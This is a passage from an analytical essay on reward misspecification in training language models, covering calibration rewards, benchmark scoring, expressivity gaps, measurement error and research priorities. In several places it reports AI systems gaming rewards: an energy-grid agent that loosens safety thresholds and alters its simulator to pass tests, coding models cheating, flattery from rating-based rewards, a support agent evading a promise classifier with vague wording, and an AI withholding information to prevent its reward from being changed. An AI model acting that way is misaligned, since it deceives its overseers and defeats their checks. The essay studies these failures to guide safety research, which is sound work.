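The estimate of α may reflect a preference for clarity as well as a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable under the base model. Some of what the paper counts as bias could therefore be a reasonable judgement of quality.

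In the paper's other main experiment, which used no training, the researchers asked models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response. For example, they asked for five jokes about coffee rather than one. This increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The models could evidently still produce varied answers, but we would expect that whether the objective or the raters had caused the collapse.

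Both explanations could be true, since a weak penalty magnifies any bias in the ratings. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by training four copies of one model, two on the ordinary ratings and two on ratings corrected for typicality, with a weak penalty for one copy in each pair and a strong penalty for the other. If the corrected ratings restored variety even with the weak penalty, the raters' taste would be the main cause. If variety returned only with the strong penalty, the objective would matter more.

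Tasks without raters would provide another test. If a program gives every valid answer to a puzzle the same reward, the optimum keeps the relative proportions of those answers, so any loss of variety among them must come from the optimiser or the limits of the network.

### Rewards for guessing

Overconfidence once seemed a likely example of a problem that reward could not correct, because rewarding only right answers never favors admitting doubt. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

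Subtracting a point for each wrong answer changes this. Guessing now earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, while abstaining still earns 0. With a penalty of k points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k):

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
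| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Kalai, Nachum and co-authors make this argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that most gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points.

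An article that OpenAI published with the paper shows that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks higher. If each error also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and the GPT-5 model scores −4.

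Scoring is only one cause of confident errors. Kalai and co-authors argue that these errors begin in pretraining, because a model can't reliably learn arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, that appear only once in its data. The scoring explains why later training doesn't teach the model to abstain.

A penalty teaches a model when to abstain, but users may also want to know how sure it is of the answers it gives. A reward that checks only whether the answer is right can't encode that preference, since it gives a confident error and a hesitant one the same score. A reward can encode it if the model has to state its confidence and the score takes that confidence into account.

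*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) bases a model's reward on both its answer and its stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average if it claims to be certain, but 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3. If the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p itself, and the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

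The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several texts. Compared with ordinary training on correctness, the new reward reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. The new reward was still a single number for each response, so a better scalar reward was enough to close most of the gap.

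The exact formula matters, though. If the trainer replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, a right answer given with confidence q would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one would earn ln(1 − q). For any given answer, the model would still maximize its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. But a model that did so with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while one that gave an answer it knew was wrong, with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence instead of its best guess.

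## What each verdict implies for research priorities

Different failures need different kinds of research. Training a model with a squared penalty made its confidence reports more honest, and the reward was still one number per response. But training a model to give two users the same verdict requires a score that covers both responses. A team that misjudges the cause of a failure may spend months on work that can't fix it.

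### A remedy for each verdict

| Verdict | Work that should help | Work that probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity gap | Scoring several responses together, constraints, separate rewards, a fuller record of the state | More labels or stronger judges for single responses |
| Unmeasurable objective | New instruments, help for evaluators, early signs that predict the outcome | More ratings from people who see the same material |
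| Proxy measurement error | Better criteria, labels, tests and judges | A richer objective language that relies on the same observations |
| Cause outside the reward | Changes to the optimiser, the starting model or the training data | Correcting a reward that already favours the right behaviour |

Separate rewards close an expressivity gap only if the trainer averages each reward before combining them. For example, a trainer who wants a model to give two users the same verdict can keep a separate reward for each user, 1 for "sound" and 0 for "flawed", and combine their averages, p and q, into the consistency score pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the trainer instead combines the rewards for each response before averaging, the result is another score for single responses, which can't encode consistency. Subramani and colleagues prove that combining averages can express any numerical objective that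 depends only on how often a policy makes each transition. This may take an impractical number of rewards in general, but the example above needs only two.

The right remedy for an unmeasurable objective depends on why nobody can measure it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, is meant for cases where the evidence exists but evaluators can't find or understand it. Two models argue for different answers, and each tries to show a human judge the flaws in the other's case. Debate can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as how a user will feel ten years from now about career advice they get today. For that, researchers could follow people who received advice in the past and look for early signs that predicted how it turned out.

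When the cause lies outside the reward, changing the reward can hide the problem. For example, a length penalty might have hidden GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers, and it would also have discouraged useful reasoning.

### A new language with the old detector

Suppose a shop's support agent sometimes promises customers a refund before looking up their order. The developers want the lookup to come first, and they decide that an ordinary reward can't express a rule about sequence. They write it in temporal logic instead, as "no promise until a lookup". They still need a classifier to detect promises, because the agent can word a promise in many different ways. Subramani and colleagues could set this problem aside because the basic terms of their formulas are the environment's own transitions.

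Say the classifier catches 95% of explicit promises but only 10% of vague ones, such as "I'm sure we can sort out your money". A conversation earns 1 if the classifier finds no violation, and an early promise earns another 0.2 because it pleases the customer. The average rewards are then:

- Looking up the order first: 1
- Making an explicit early promise: 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25
- Making a vague early promise: 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1

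The policy learns to make vague promises. It would have learned the same thing from an ordinary reward with the same classifier, because a score of the finished conversation can already depend on the sequence of events. If the developers improve the classifier until it catches more than 20% of vague promises, looking up the order first earns more reward than making a vague promise.

The formula may still be useful. A manager can read it and notice, for example, that it omits store credit. If the original judge checked only whether a lookup occurred somewhere in the conversation, the formula would also correct that criterion. The developers could have found out which problem they had by asking people to mark the promises in 100 failed conversations and comparing those marks with the classifier's.

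Developers can also make the opposite mistake, which is to improve the labels when the labels aren't the problem. Suppose a model gives a poem a slightly higher mark when the author asks for a review than when a stranger does, and both marks are fair. Labeling individual reviews more carefully won't remove the difference.

### The case for richer objectives

Subramani and colleagues argue that researchers should extend reward learning beyond Markov rewards. Most existing methods assume that a Markov reward can express the task, so they can't learn objectives that no Markov reward can express. Researchers have begun to learn reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and limit average rewards from data. However, Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, and say this makes it difficult to recommend one. Language model developers would gain less than robotics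 researchers from a language for describing sequences of events, because they can already score a finished response however they like.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue for keeping several rewards separate. They were replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that no weighting will select certain compromises. For example, suppose three replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for usefulness and safety. Under any weighted average, the balanced reply scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5.

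This is a limit of weighted sums. A designer can instead score each reply by the lower of its two marks, which still produces a single number: 4 for the balanced reply and 0 for the others. The objection applies to scalar rewards in general only when the designer cares about averages over many replies, as with a limit on how often a fault may occur.

Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason to score objectives separately, even when a scalar reward would be enough. Developers can then see which objective a model sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system learn policies for many possible trade-offs and that its overseers choose one, review the results, and choose again if necessary. The system could also defer to people when their preferred trade-off is unclear. Training a large language model for every trade-off would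 take a lot of compute, but recording separate scores takes little. After a release like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, developers could use separate scores to check whether user ratings had risen while honesty fell.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes the milder recommendation that researchers keep using rewards but learn what a Markov reward assumes and consider other ways of describing goals. Its main example of such an assumption is the completeness axiom, which holds that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers deny that people can always do this, for instance when they have to weigh happiness against justice.

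For training, missing comparisons do less harm than conflicting ones. Suppose designers can't say whether a tactful reply A is better than a frank reply B, but they know that correcting a spelling mistake in A would improve it. Scores of 1 for A, 2 for the corrected version and 1.5 for B are consistent with every judgement they made. But these scores also rank B above A, which the designers never did, and training will favour B over A as a result. Designers who want the model to leave such choices to the user can reward it for doing so.

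Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basis of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. On their view, learning a reward from preferences suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all their values on one scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. They offer this as a research agenda and don't claim to have proved any part of it.

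Part of this agenda would change only what a reward measures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers treat a rater's judgement about one norm as if it were an overall preference. A developer could instead ask raters whether an assistant should have challenged the user's claim, rather than which reply they like better. The answer can serve as an ordinary reward, and it would correct the mistaken criterion behind much of the flattery in personal advice. Richer representations matter more for their other proposals, such as giving each option a range or list of values when people can't settle on one number.

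### The case for better measurement

Two laboratories' accounts of their own failures support work on measurement, because both laboratories made progress without a new kind of objective. The Qwen Team nearly eliminated cheating by using more reliable coding tasks and closer monitoring, and OpenAI traced the flattery in its GPT-4o update partly to a reward based on user ratings.

Better measurement also remains useful if researchers later adopt a richer formalism. A classifier that recognises vague promises would improve both the shop's ordinary reward and its temporal-logic formula. A new formalism doesn't help anyone recognise a promise.

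Developers tend to look for faults in labels and tests first, so we can't infer from their successes how many failures have another cause. For example, none of the experiments on flattery compared separate and paired scores from the same judge. Better instruments can also lose their value once developers train against them, as OpenAI's monitor of a model's reasoning did. Developers who want to know whether a repair worked should keep at least one good instrument out of training.

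### Objectives that designers never finish

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) expect misspecification to persist whichever kind of research improves. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, they compare a reward function to a contract. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists and lawyers have found that nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

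Most of the causes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list are familiar forms of measurement error. Designers may fail to imagine a situation, or they may decide that covering it would cost too much. Trainers may be unable to measure an objective, just as a court may be unable to verify a fact. In each of these cases, some reward could still encode what the designers want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest to an expressivity gap when they point out that individual preferences alone don't determine what is best for a society, and that people also have to decide collectively which values to pursue.

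The comparison is most useful for the remedies it suggests. People who sign a contract can plan to renegotiate it when they know more, and can rely on courts and customs to supply missing terms. A court would probably not expect the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to infer such implied terms by predicting what the surrounding community would accept. They also warn that a system that expects its designers to rewrite its reward might withhold information to prevent the change.

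In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. A user who asks what to do in the evening doesn't need to say that the suggestion should be legal, so a model that recommends a bar where alcohol is prohibited has missed an implied term. They suggest that models should learn social norms, and that the people affected should help shape objectives that developers have left open.

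Stanczak and colleagues also attribute long-winded answers to an incomplete contract. That explanation doesn't fit the WebGPT experiment well, because its reward model exaggerated a slight preference for length in the labels. Adding implied terms wouldn't correct a network that had mislearned the stated ones. Trainers would also still need measurement to judge whether a model followed the implied terms. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave such technical details to later work.

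In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed reward based only on outcomes becomes dangerous once an agent is capable enough. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designers could correct this fault once they noticed it, but they couldn't list every such fault in advance.

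There is a proven lower limit on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the limit is D/a bits. The term a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designers want a safe outcome at least half the time, and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

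Developers already handle far larger datasets than that. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. But D measures the information needed to find any safe outcome. If many outcomes are safe, this is much less than the information needed to describe a particular one. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The simplest case also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent.

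Their two remedies don't depend on the exact number. The first limits how strongly the agent optimises, through a KL penalty or early stopping. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can then do some good. The second keeps correcting the objective while the agent works, so designers don't have to foresee every fault.

### Which limit will matter later

Someone who accepts that measurement error explains most failures today might still prioritize research on expressivity, on the grounds that expressivity gaps will account for a larger share of failures as measurement improves. Suppose measurement errors cause 30 failures in every 100 responses and an expressivity gap causes 2. If each new generation of evaluators halves the failures from measurement error, they fall below 2 per 100 after four generations, and the expressivity gap then causes more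 failures.

The calculation assumes that policies stay the same while evaluators improve. If each generation of policies also exploits twice as many of the remaining errors, measurement continues to cause 30 failures. The simulations by Pan and colleagues provide some evidence of this, because the true reward sometimes collapsed as policies became more capable. But Zhang's coding model did not exploit its weak tests more as training continued, although that model was small.

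Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a perfect optimiser can cause a disaster by misjudging a single outcome. Suppose two railway switches have four possible combinations, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A controller that agrees with people about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 combinations, and if people consider none of them perfect, even a guarantee that the controller misjudges at most one can't rule out such a disaster. The theorem proves only that disastrous values could satisfy this guarantee, so it doesn't establish how often training would produce them.

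Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation. One is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. It chooses at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. With ten switches and one crash wrongly scored as the best option, a controller that picks from the top 10% causes the crash about 1% of the time instead of every time. That is still far too often for a railway, but the method could be useful where mistakes do less harm.

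Greater capability may also make some expressivity gaps less important, because the way a reward ranks poor policies matters less as training gets closer to the optimum. This won't help with gaps that affect the optimum itself, such as a reward's inability to express the demand that every user get the same verdict. Those gaps may become more common if developers ask more often for fairness or variety across many conversations.

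The argument for research on more expressive objectives is strongest where measurement is already good and the objective depends on many responses together. For most other tasks, measurement will probably remain the bigger limit, because stronger policies exploit more of its errors. Formal verification of code is a partial exception, but its remaining failures have come from wrong specifications, which are also measurement errors.

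### Dividing the effort

A developer can rank possible repairs by the harm they would remove per week of work. For each failure, multiply how often it happens by the harm it does each time, then by the probability that the diagnosis is right and the share of failures that a correct repair would remove. Dividing by the number of weeks gives the rate. This table uses invented figures:

| Failure | Harm per 10,000 answers | Diagnosis is right | Share removed | Weeks | Harm removed per week |
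|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 3,000 × 1 = 3,000 | 90% | 50% | 3 | 450 |
| Flattery about serious decisions | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 150 |
| Deleting a user's files | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 50% | 80% | 8 | 500 |

Deleted files are the first priority, although they are by far the rarest failure. Padding ranks ahead of flattery because its cause is clearer and it is quicker to fix, even though flattery does more harm in total.

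The developer should check a diagnosis first if the check takes less time than the wrong repair would waste on average. For flattery, there is a 40% chance of wasting 10 weeks, or 4 weeks on average. Showing raters the correct answers to see whether their choices change is therefore worthwhile if it takes a week.

Some causes take much less effort to check for than others. Looking for an expressivity gap means writing down the conflicting demands and comparing the policies' values, which may take an afternoon. Scoring failing and wanted responses with the existing reward requires no training and shows whether the reward favoured the failure. Relabelling a sample takes longer, and retraining with a corrected reward usually takes the most effort. It therefore makes sense to look for an expressivity gap early, even when one is unlikely, and to fund a new objective language only after finding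 conflicting demands that the current reward can't satisfy.

The ranking is unreliable for disasters that nobody has observed. If a failure never occurs in 10,000 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a failure with a harm of 10,000 per occurrence would be worse than all three failures in the table combined. Developers can reduce such risks before they know the cause, for example by keeping backups and denying an agent permission to delete files.
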